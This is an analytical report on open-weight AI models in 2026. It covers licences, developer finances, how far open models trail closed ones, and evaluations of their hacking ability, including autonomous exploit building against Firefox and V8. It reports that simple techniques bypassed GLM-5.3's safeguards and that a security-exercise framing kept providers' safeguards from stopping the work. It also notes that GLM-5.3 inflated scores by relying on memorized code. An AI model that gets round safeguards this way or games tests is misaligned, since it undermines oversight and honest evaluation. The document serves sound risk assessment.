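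Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, but on 16 November it launched the successor, Qwen4-Max, only through its own services. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, gives the price as $1.50 per million input tokens (word fragments). According to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, Alibaba plans to open smaller Qwen4 models. Keeping the strongest model closed while opening smaller ones is ordinary tiered release. The same summary notes that Qwen3.8-Max was the first Max model with public weights, so Alibaba returned to its earlier practice when it kept Qwen4-Max closed.

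The closure probably didn't lower the open frontier much, because people could still use Moonshot's Kimi K3.1, a strong open model. Stan reports that in Alibaba's published charts, Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on the coding test DeepSWE, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 and Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2.

### Charging the companies that host

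As a middle course between open and closed release, some developers let anyone download the weights but charge companies that sell access to them. When Moonshot AI published K2 in July 2025, very large commercial users only had to display the model's name, as Willison noted. The licence for K3 is stricter. A company that sells access to models, with total revenue above $20 million over any twelve months, must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Internal use remains free.

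The threshold applies to all revenue of the company and its affiliates, not just revenue from Kimi. Huxiu points out that a start-up with $19 million of revenue, all from selling model access, owes nothing, while a large cloud provider that has just started offering K3 may need a deal immediately. By August 2026 the terms varied widely between developers.

| Model | Published | What a company selling access must do |
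|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | August | Keep the copyright notice |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | August | Keep the copyright notice |
| MiniMax M3 | June | Get authorisation if the product earns over $20 million a year |
| Kimi K3 | July | Make an agreement if total revenue exceeds $20 million |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August | Make an agreement if total revenue exceeds $50 million |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August | Get permission at any revenue |

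Alibaba's terms also cover companies that build coding and office assistants, and the licence lists Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples, according to Huxiu. Alibaba seems willing to let people build a translation tool on its best weights, but not a competitor to its own assistants. Flash-Next was a preview of the Qwen4 design, and the stricter terms in late August came shortly before Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max altogether.

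These licences could encourage developers to keep releasing open models, although Alibaba's turned out to be a step towards closure. If Moonshot collects a share of what other companies earn from K3, it has a reason to publish a better K4. Global Times' *US cloud giants in talks to host China’s Kimi K3* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and was asking for up to 30% of their revenue from K3 services.

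So far the licences have brought in little proven revenue. SiliconFlow, China's largest independent host, earned about $7.7 million in 2025, according to Huxiu, well below the thresholds. Another difficulty, according to Interconnected, is that Washington can prohibit a contract with an American host more easily than a download.

On 13 August, DeepSeek published the new V4-Pro weights with almost no conditions. To earn more, it raised its own peak price for output the same day, from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had reportedly told investors that other companies couldn't run the model as cheaply as DeepSeek could. Huxiu cautions that the higher price makes it easier for those companies to compete.

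These arrangements affect who profits from a model but do almost nothing to contain its capabilities. A private user can download K3 for free, and a licence fee won't deter someone planning a crime.

### Can Z.ai afford to stay open?

Z.ai is the best test of whether a company can make money by opening its flagship models, because its shares trade in Hong Kong and it has to publish accounts. According to CAISI, its 2025 revenue was $105 million. Its market value was $7 billion when it listed in January 2026. By 17 July it was $65 billion, about 620 times its 2025 revenue, so investors were paying mostly for future growth.

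Zhipu has since achieved some of that growth. Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) reports revenue of 954 million yuan for the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier, with 86.5% of it from selling access to its models. At the end of August the company put its annualised revenue from this business at $1.6 billion. That figure is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it could be too high if August was unusually good. Still, that month brought in about $133 million, more than the whole of 2025.

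Research costs are the problem. Z.ai spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development in the half-year, 2.2 times its revenue. Its gross profit, the revenue left after the cost of providing the service, was about 250 million yuan, which covered only 12% of that spending.

The August figure looks much better. If Z.ai sustained annual revenue of $1.6 billion and kept the 24.6% gross margin it earned on model access in the first half, its gross profit would be about $390 million a year. That would cover nearly two-thirds of its research spending, which was roughly $620 million a year at the first-half rate. This calculation excludes sales and administrative costs, and research spending will almost certainly rise.

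For now, shareholders can cover Z.ai's losses. The company raised about HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion) in July, according to *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* (李, 2026). That would cover more than six years of losses at the first-half rate, but it would run out much sooner if the next models cost several times as much to train. New money may also be harder to raise, because Z.ai's shares had fallen about 60% from their June peak by the end of August.

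These accounts don't show that openness is holding back profits. Z.ai's average price for model access roughly doubled during 2026 while use of its platform grew more than fortyfold, even though anyone could download its flagship models and compete with it. But Z.ai now has far more revenue to protect than when it started publishing its best models. Shareholders who want profits sooner could reasonably ask what it would earn if customers could get its models only from Z.ai, and they could cite Alibaba's decision in November as a precedent.

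### Rising costs and the people who might pay them

The best argument that developers will stop openly releasing models near the frontier is that these models are becoming too expensive to give away. The newsletter Interconnects argued in March 2026 that giving models away to sell something else works while models are cheap, but is hard to sustain when competing costs billions of dollars. It predicted that the number of open developers would fall to a few, probably sooner than the number of closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the open developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

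Four months later Lambert, who writes the newsletter, was less sure. He had expected training costs to widen the gap between open and closed models, but said the gap seemed to be narrowing. One possible reason is that Chinese labs get more out of each dollar. In his illustration, a model that costs Anthropic $10 billion costs Moonshot $4 billion, so rising costs would take longer to drive Moonshot out. A Moonshot engineer's explanation to him was that catching up is cheaper than going first.

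Gee argues that open models will flourish whatever happens to any one developer, since Nvidia, the cloud companies and many independent labs all have reasons to support them. He is probably right that open models will remain plentiful. It is less certain that they will include models near the top, because someone has to keep paying for each expensive generation. Gee lists continued commitment among the conditions for the strategy to work, and Meta shows how easily a rich company's commitment can lapse.

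Governments might pay as well. In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, committed to openness as a strategy in a speech that Lambert and Brand discuss, and at about the same time Alibaba announced that its next large model would be open. The speech probably made it awkward for Chinese companies to close their models, but it contained no detailed plan, and Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max four months later without waiting for a change of policy. In the United States, Zuckerberg called for lower barriers to open models so that American companies could compete with Chinese ones, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Lowering barriers would cost a government much less than paying for training.

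Rising costs would help containment mainly by reducing the number of developers that have to stay closed. If each capable developer has a 90% chance of staying closed, the chance that none opens is 53% with six developers and 81% with two. In late 2026 the number was well above two, and the developers nearest the open frontier were less than 90% likely to keep their best models closed. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek had all published theirs within the previous six months. For the second premise to hold, all three would have to stop, and no new latecomer could take their place.

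## How far open models trail closed ones

The third premise of the containment argument is that open models take a long time to match closed ones in hazardous skills. General ability is a good place to start, because evaluators have compared open and closed models on many general tests since 2023. Their estimates of the lag in 2026 range from about three to ten months, depending largely on which tests they use. The lag is probably closer to six or seven months than to three.

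### Turning scores into months

An open model's lag is the number of days between its release and that of the first closed model to score at least as high on the same test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag on the Progress Index, a scale the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to track models over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026.

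The lag then grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. By 3 December it was 93 days. Lags at release therefore understate how far open models trail, and they vary a lot. Raschka's figures are 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon Ergo, the best American open model in December 2026.

The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on 3 December, which made the score gap 31 points. The score gap can widen while the time lag stays the same. In the invented example below, closed models start at 100 and open models always match them six months later. After month 12, closed models improve twice as fast as before.

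| Month | Best closed model | Best open model | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 110 | 100 | 10 | 6 months |
| 12 | 120 | 110 | 10 | 6 months |
| 18 | 140 | 120 | 20 | 6 months |
| 24 | 160 | 140 | 20 | 6 months |

Open models reach 140 in month 24, instead of month 30 at the old pace, even though the score gap has doubled. If 140 is the hazard threshold, the public has less time to prepare. Someone who watched only the score gap would miss this, because open models would seem to be falling behind.

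### Estimates on Epoch's index

A benchmark stops being useful once most models do well on it. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by combining results from many benchmarks into one scale. In the May 2026 version, the original GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5 scores 150.

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. At times there was no lag. In mid-2024, for example, Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model.

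Epoch AI next estimated an average lag of four months over the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. The rise from 3.5 months may not be real, given the uncertainty in the first estimate.

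The 5% rule makes open models' lag look shorter. When Epoch instead required an open model to score higher than the closed one, the average lag rose from four months to six. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when Moonshot published it on 20 April 2026, less than the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. The best closed model on 20 April was GPT-5.4 Pro, 6.1 points ahead of Kimi. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro three days later, which widened the gap to almost 8 points but added only three days to Kimi's lag.

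The average score gap also supports the stricter figure. Epoch puts the gap at 8 points and compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so an open model with that gap probably trails by more than four months.

### Public and private tests

Developers can tune a model to a public test or let its questions get into the training data, but they can't easily do either with a private test. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks compared how far open models trail closed ones on public and private tests. It measured the time from when a closed model first crossed a score threshold to when an open model crossed the same one, with thresholds usually set every five percentage points. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them 4.3 months later.

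Across about 110 such crossings, open models lagged by four to six months on the nine public tests and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. Epoch likewise warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more to public ones, and that its own averages may therefore understate the lag.

The private results have their own problems, which mostly make the lag look longer. Evaluators often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and these companies sometimes run the models badly. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, one of the private tests, and this could have raised closed models' scores. Benchmarks also tend to include more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross a threshold by luck.

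In October 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Kimi scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of the index, with 60% of the weight on tests whose questions or answers are private. On this version, Kimi scored 46, twelve points behind Opus 5.5 and eleven behind Astra.

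The new version also introduced different tasks, so private questions may not explain the whole change. The scales differ too, so a twelve-point gap on the new one doesn't mean the lag is four times as long as when the gap was three points on the old one. But a change of scale can't explain why Kimi fell behind a model it had just beaten. Artificial Analysis had already added private tests to an earlier version in September, "to prevent gaming".

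These results suggest that Raschka's three-month estimate is too low. On his scale, Kimi K3.1 Pro is level with Claude Fable 5.1, but Artificial Analysis's new version includes a test of 1,000 hard academic questions on which Fable 5.1 scored 60% and Kimi 37%. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that open models were about seven months behind closed ones on a visual task, working out furniture assembly from photos of IKEA builds.

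### Whether open models are catching up faster

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, published by SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that open models' lag behind closed ones grows and shrinks in cycles. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning models and agents. At the start of each era, a closed developer makes an advance and pulls ahead. Other developers then work out what it did and copy it.

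Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview in the reasoning era and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 in the agent era. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era.

Three eras give only two comparisons, and the choice of starting model affects the result. GPT-5.2 outscored Opus 4.5 on their own tests, and open models took six months to match it. The 17-benchmark analysis found the opposite trend, with the lag at its shortest around January 2025 and growing since. Both findings can be true, because matching the first model of an era doesn't mean matching the latest. In the agent era, OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average, so by the time an open developer had matched Opus 4.5, the leading companies had released newer models.

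There is stronger evidence for the cycles than for the halving, and the cycles make any forecast based on an average less reliable. A closed developer that discovers a new kind of capability may have it to itself for most of a year, even if open models had nearly caught up on everything before it. Interconnects says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep gaining the ability to do new and more valuable tasks. Dborin, in *Prediction*, forecast that a frontier open model would come out on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind.

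### Uneven skills and test settings

On the new Artificial Analysis index, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any tested model on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, but it scored 34% on scientific research tasks, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. The first result doesn't show that open models have caught up in general, but a reader who sees only the overall index would miss that the lag on one useful skill was already zero. Missing this is the more dangerous mistake if the skill is hazardous, so hacking needs its own measurements.

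Evaluators can also fail to get a model's best performance. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, a difference almost twice the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi. If an evaluator tests an open model with poor settings or on a badly configured host, part of the measured lag is an artefact of the test. Cloutier and colleagues ran open models with software and hardware from when each model was released, which is fair for dating a release but leaves out anything users later learned to do with the models.

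Open models probably trail closed ones by more in everyday work than their scores suggest. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the SemiAnalysis tests, yet the firm's staff still preferred Fable, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it. Lambert similarly says, in predictions quoted in 4o4-ai's *my bets on open models mid 2026*, that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open models with similar scores.

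### Models that nobody outside can test

All these estimates compare models that outsiders can use. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Public comparisons understate the lag if we count it from the day a closed developer first has a capability.

Cloutier and colleagues give two examples of how long developers wait to release a model after training it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they assume, the public waited 114 days for Fable 5, the version with safeguards. Adding those 114 days to Raschka's 93-day lag would give 207 days, or nearly seven months.

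That sum is only a rough guide, because open developers also have models before the public does. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before publishing its weights, and must have had the model for some time before that. A fair comparison would count from the end of training for both open and closed models, but developers rarely publish those dates.

For defence, the lag is usually best measured from a closed model's public release, because outsiders can rarely prepare for a model they don't know about. For forecasting what open developers can build, it is more useful to count from when the closed developer first had the model internally, since that shows how far ahead closed developers are.

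### What computing power can explain

The best reason to expect open models to stay behind is that their developers have less computing power. Anthropic outspent Z.ai and MiniMax tenfold in 2025. A developer with more money can train larger models and also try more ideas, since AI developers use most of their computing power for experiments.

Epoch AI examined whether poorer developers could catch up by becoming more efficient. A new training method narrows the gap only if it helps them more than it helps the leaders. If it makes everyone three times as efficient, a leader with a tenfold advantage keeps it.

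Copying helps followers catch up. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But even a developer that knew exactly what to copy would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leaders would keep improving meanwhile. Training on closed models' outputs may save followers several times as much computing power as it uses, though Epoch doubts that all these methods together can offset a tenfold disadvantage.

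A constant advantage in computing power should produce a constant lag, although Lambert had expected rising costs to widen the gap. If a leader's effective computing power (its hardware multiplied by the efficiency of its methods) grows tenfold every year, a follower with a tenth as much is a year behind. It stays a year behind as long as both grow at the same rate. If copying makes the follower's hardware three times as productive, the lag falls to about six months. The leader's hardware advantage would then have to grow from tenfold to about thirtyfold to restore the one-year lag.

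Real models can deviate widely from this rule. By Epoch's estimates, xAI used about 86 times as much computation to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on the Epoch index, 148.2 against 147.4. Epoch calls its computation estimate for Grok 4 speculative and suspects that xAI trained the model inefficiently.

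Closed developers' advantage in computing power could grow, because American companies are building enormous data centres while export controls restrict the chips that Chinese developers can buy. Closed developers can also use their strongest models to speed up their research before anyone else has access to them. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* adds that they may pull ahead by training models directly on feedback from users. Tang Jie, the head of the Chinese developer Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

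Chinese developers could narrow the lag by renting chips abroad, smuggling them in or, later, buying better domestic ones. A rich company could narrow it much faster by publishing the weights of its best model. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, about twice its estimate of how far open models trailed closed ones over roughly the same period. The difference is probably due in part to Meta, an American company that published some of the strongest open models of those years.

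By December 2026 the positions had reversed. Raschka found the best American open model 177 days behind the closed frontier and the Chinese model Kimi 93 days behind. Without the Chinese releases, the lag would have been almost twice as long. The lag is short partly because developers near the frontier choose to publish their models, so the third premise depends on the second.

### When the capability fits on a home computer

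Few people own the hardware to run the largest open models, so these are less widely available than their licences allow. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

A later result fits that estimate. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted model with 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9 on the Epoch index in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level ten months earlier. A 35-billion-parameter model would take up about 20 gigabytes if it used the same number of bytes per parameter as Kimi K3's published files, small enough to fit in the memory of a high-end gaming graphics card.

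Benchmark scores may overstate what small models can do. Epoch notes that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge, and that developers may tune small models to particular benchmarks. A small model that matches last year's best model on an index may therefore lack some of its factual knowledge.

People without the hardware can pay a company to run a large open model for them. Fireworks, one such company, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. But a hosting company can filter requests and ban customers, much as a closed developer can. To use a large open model without that supervision, someone has to buy or rent a server and install the model on it. A well-funded group can do that as soon as the weights are public, while a person with only a gaming computer may have to wait several more months for a smaller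 model of similar ability.

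## Hacking ability in open models

The third premise requires open models to lag far behind closed ones in hazardous skills, and evaluators have measured this lag best in hacking. Their 2026 estimates range from about four to seven months. The lag in general ability is at least as long, so hacking gives the premise little support. During the summer, open models passed skill levels that had alarmed governments and developers in the spring, although the best closed models were far ahead by then. These results don't show how far open models lag in biology or chemistry, which need their own tests.

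### Skill tasks and simulated networks

In a skill task, a model has to do one thing, such as find the flaw in a program or break a cipher. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses 70 such tasks. Eighteen need some technical background, 25 need one to three years of security experience, 19 need three to ten, and eight need more than ten. A model gets five attempts at each task.

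ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures in more depth how well models build exploits. It uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. As CAISI explains, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Each flaw has 16 possible achievements, from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which means running any code the attacker likes. The score is the percentage of these achievements that the model reaches.

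Evaluators build simulated networks to test whether a model can plan a long attack and recover when a step fails, which skill tasks don't show. AISI's "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in. The network has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers also made sure that the attack can be completed.

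These omissions all favour the attacker. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a paper by Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), cites a March 2026 finding by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that models' attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. A company that watches its network might therefore stop an attack that succeeds in the simulation. But many companies don't watch closely, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. A simulation without defenders is therefore a decent model of a badly run small firm, though not of a bank.

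### A lag of four to seven months

AISI compared two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. On the skill tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

Both models did worse on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best hacking models even when it was new. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks. It also can't tell why a model gets stuck. For example, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, either because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

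AISI estimates from these results that the lag is four to seven months. It had found a lag of six to ten months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6. Its general ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Judging by release dates, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind closed models in hacking and six months behind in general ability.

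Epoch AI found the opposite pattern, with open models further behind in hacking than in general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch's average lag for general ability was four months, or six under its stricter rule. The evaluators therefore disagree about whether the lag is greater in hacking than in other skills, and the difference is small enough that the choice of tests could explain it.

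The security company Irregular runs a third set of tests, which includes multistage attack scenarios in simulated networks. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on these scenarios at the end of 2025. GLM-5.2 solved none in 2026, and Kimi K3 was the first open model to solve one. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular had seen the same progress in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2. Moonshot published K3's weights about seven months after OpenAI released GPT-5.2, a lag at the upper end of AISI's range.

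### What an attempt costs

Open models were much cheaper to run than the closed models they matched. AISI calculated the cost of a long attempt (100 million tokens) on a simulated network at the developers' advertised prices. It also compared costs on skill tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Model | One network run | One skill task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
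| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

One run with Opus 4.5 cost as much as 71 runs with V4-Pro, though the difference has probably shrunk because DeepSeek raised its prices in August. The lower price also helps only if V4-Pro sometimes succeeds. It got less far through The Last Ones than Opus 4.5 did, and more attempts won't help if it always stalls at the same step.

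A model that succeeds only occasionally can make up for its poor reliability with repeated attempts if they are cheap. If it completes an attack one time in ten, 22 attempts give it a 90% chance of at least one success. A model that succeeds seven times in ten needs only two attempts to reach that chance. Even at $85 a run, the 22 attempts would cost less than $1,900.

On a real network, each of those attempts gives the defenders another chance to notice the attack. This matters less to a criminal who doesn't care which company he breaks into, since he can target a different one each time.

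### Kimi K3 and the moving frontier

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. Their preliminary assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found K3 ahead of every earlier open model but well behind the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the American models averaged 76% on ExploitBench.

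| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Yet K3 completed The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. The strongest closed models completed The Last Ones six or seven times in ten. The two institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once someone directs it and gives it initial access.

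The institutes tested the American models with their filters off to measure their full ability. In July, the public could use K3, which scored 32%, without a filter, but could use the leading models, which scored 76%, only with safeguards that customers can't remove. For someone planning a crime, the practical difference was therefore smaller than the scores alone would indicate.

K3 could finish the attack despite being so far behind because closed models had improved extremely quickly. In March, according to the National Cyber Security Centre, no public model could complete a realistic simulated attack on a company. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April, and both completed The Last Ones. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts. With so few attempts, K3's one success is statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.5's two. By the end of July, anyone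 could download a model that had done something no public model could do in March.

On ExploitBench, too, an open model can score far below the closed frontier without being weak by the standards of a few months ago. Mythos Preview scored 57% in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, and by late July the leading American models averaged 76%, a rise of 19 points in under four months, or at least five points a month. At that pace, a model that exactly matched the closed frontier of five months earlier would be at least 25 points behind the current one.

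### GLM-5.3 reaches the level of April

In July it was still unclear whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April, and AISI warned that its results couldn't predict this. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. *GLM-5.3*, the model's download page, states that it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, that every gain came from further training, and that its scores on exploitation benchmarks more than doubled. It calls this ability "emergent", although Z.ai had trained the model for it.

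Japan's AI Safety Institute tested the claim. On 2 October it had reported, after comparing GLM-5.2 with two Claude models, that advanced exploit development had spread to open models only to a limited extent. Four weeks later it published very different results for GLM-5.3, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports.

In its first test on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 out of 16, well below its predecessor. The institute read the logs and found that the model had never submitted anything for marking on 32 of the 41 flaws. It changed three settings, which mostly affected whether the model could see its own earlier reasoning, and reran the test. GLM-5.3 then scored 8.34, or 52%, and achieved arbitrary code execution on seven flaws.

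| Model | CAISI, July | Japan's institute, October |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | not tested |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | not tested |
| GLM-5.3 | not tested | 52% |

Scores from two institutes aren't strictly comparable, but GLM-5.2 got the same score from both, and Opus 4.8 scored slightly lower in Japan. So GLM-5.3 was probably close to Mythos Preview at developing exploits. Other testers got similar figures. Z.ai reported about 54%, and CAISI later got about 61% by taking the best of three attempts at each flaw.

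Anthropic reached the same conclusion in September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) compares GLM-5.3's ability to build complete exploits on its own with that of Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders five months earlier. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic sells a competing closed model and has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of open weights, but the government institutes' scores support its conclusion here.

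This is the clearest case so far of an open model approaching a capability level that a developer had treated as a hazard threshold. In April, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview's hacking ability too dangerous for general release. By the end of August, the leading closed models were well beyond that level, but a model with roughly the same ability at exploit development as Mythos Preview was free to download.

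GLM-5.3 was also cheap to use. The Japanese institute estimated that attempting all 41 flaws cost $679, or about $17 each. In August 2026, the security company Semgrep found that GLM-5.3 detected vulnerabilities about as well as Opus 4.8 and cost far less to run.

GLM-5.3 did better than Kimi K3 on long attacks. Irregular tested it on 13 multistage scenarios, and it refused none and completed three at least once. Irregular called this result the best it had recorded for an open model, but AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trailed leading models.

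Some of GLM-5.3's scores for finding flaws are probably too high. Axios reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But Pogorelec describes a separate experiment in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, GLM-5.3 had used memorized code from the program. Memorizing the original code makes a planted flaw easier to spot, but it helps much less with a genuine flaw, because the original contains it too. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so memorization may inflate all the models' scores without changing the ranking much.

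### Working exploits for current Firefox releases

Mozilla develops the Firefox browser in public, so a security fix can appear in the published code before users receive it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), which Epoch AI published at the end of October, tested whether GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to attack the version people were still running. All the releases tested came out after GLM-5.3, so memorization can't explain the results.

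It succeeded against all six Firefox releases from 17 September to 26 October. Each time, it produced a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards stopped the work, but the researchers had told the model it was a security exercise.

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch spent over $100,000 on the Firefox experiments, and the six successful attacks account for only about $6,000. The rest paid for earlier trials and a realistic offline copy of the environment. A criminal would have to repeat some of this work before attacks cost $1,000 per release. The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a separate, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so the next attack should be harder.

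Anthropic reports that in an earlier, similar experiment, the closed model Mythos Preview turned 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches into working exploits. This result isn't directly comparable to GLM-5.3's six out of six, because Anthropic counted individual patches, while Epoch needed only one successful attack on each release. GLM-5.3 could fail on most of the fixes in a release and still count as succeeding on that release. Mythos Preview's exploits also ran the attacker's code, which is more serious than reading a file.

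Epoch spent roughly another $100,000 on tests against Chrome, where GLM-5.3 failed. This result is a useful check on ExploitBench, which uses Chrome's V8 engine. The Japanese institute had warned that the benchmark tested V8 without the protections that surround it in a real browser. A model that can take control of the engine in a laboratory may still be unable to break into the browser people use.

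Epoch did not treat the failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from open models. It noted that Moonshot was about to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work, based on early benchmark figures. Those figures are Moonshot's own and may be too high, since K3.1 Pro did noticeably worse on general ability once evaluators added private tests.

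### Whether the hardest skills stay closed

In July there was a good argument that open models could copy ordinary hacking skills but not the hardest ones. Neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 had achieved code execution on any V8 flaw. K3 had also solved none of the open-ended research tasks that Irregular gave it on real targets. The Decoder suggested why this might last. If K3 had learned mostly from Claude's answers, it would have seen few advanced attacks, because Anthropic's filters block requests for them.

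GLM-5.3 achieved code execution a few weeks later, so whatever limited K3 did not limit every open developer. Z.ai says it let the model practise hacking in controlled environments. A developer can do this without a closed model's answers because a computer can check whether an exploit works.

The argument still holds in a weaker form, since at any given time the best closed models can do things that no open model can. The leading American models achieved code execution on 20 flaws in July, and GLM-5.3 achieved it on seven in October. But this is evidence that dangerous capabilities reach open models later, not that they are contained. Only closed models could achieve code execution in V8 in July, and an open model could do it by the end of August.

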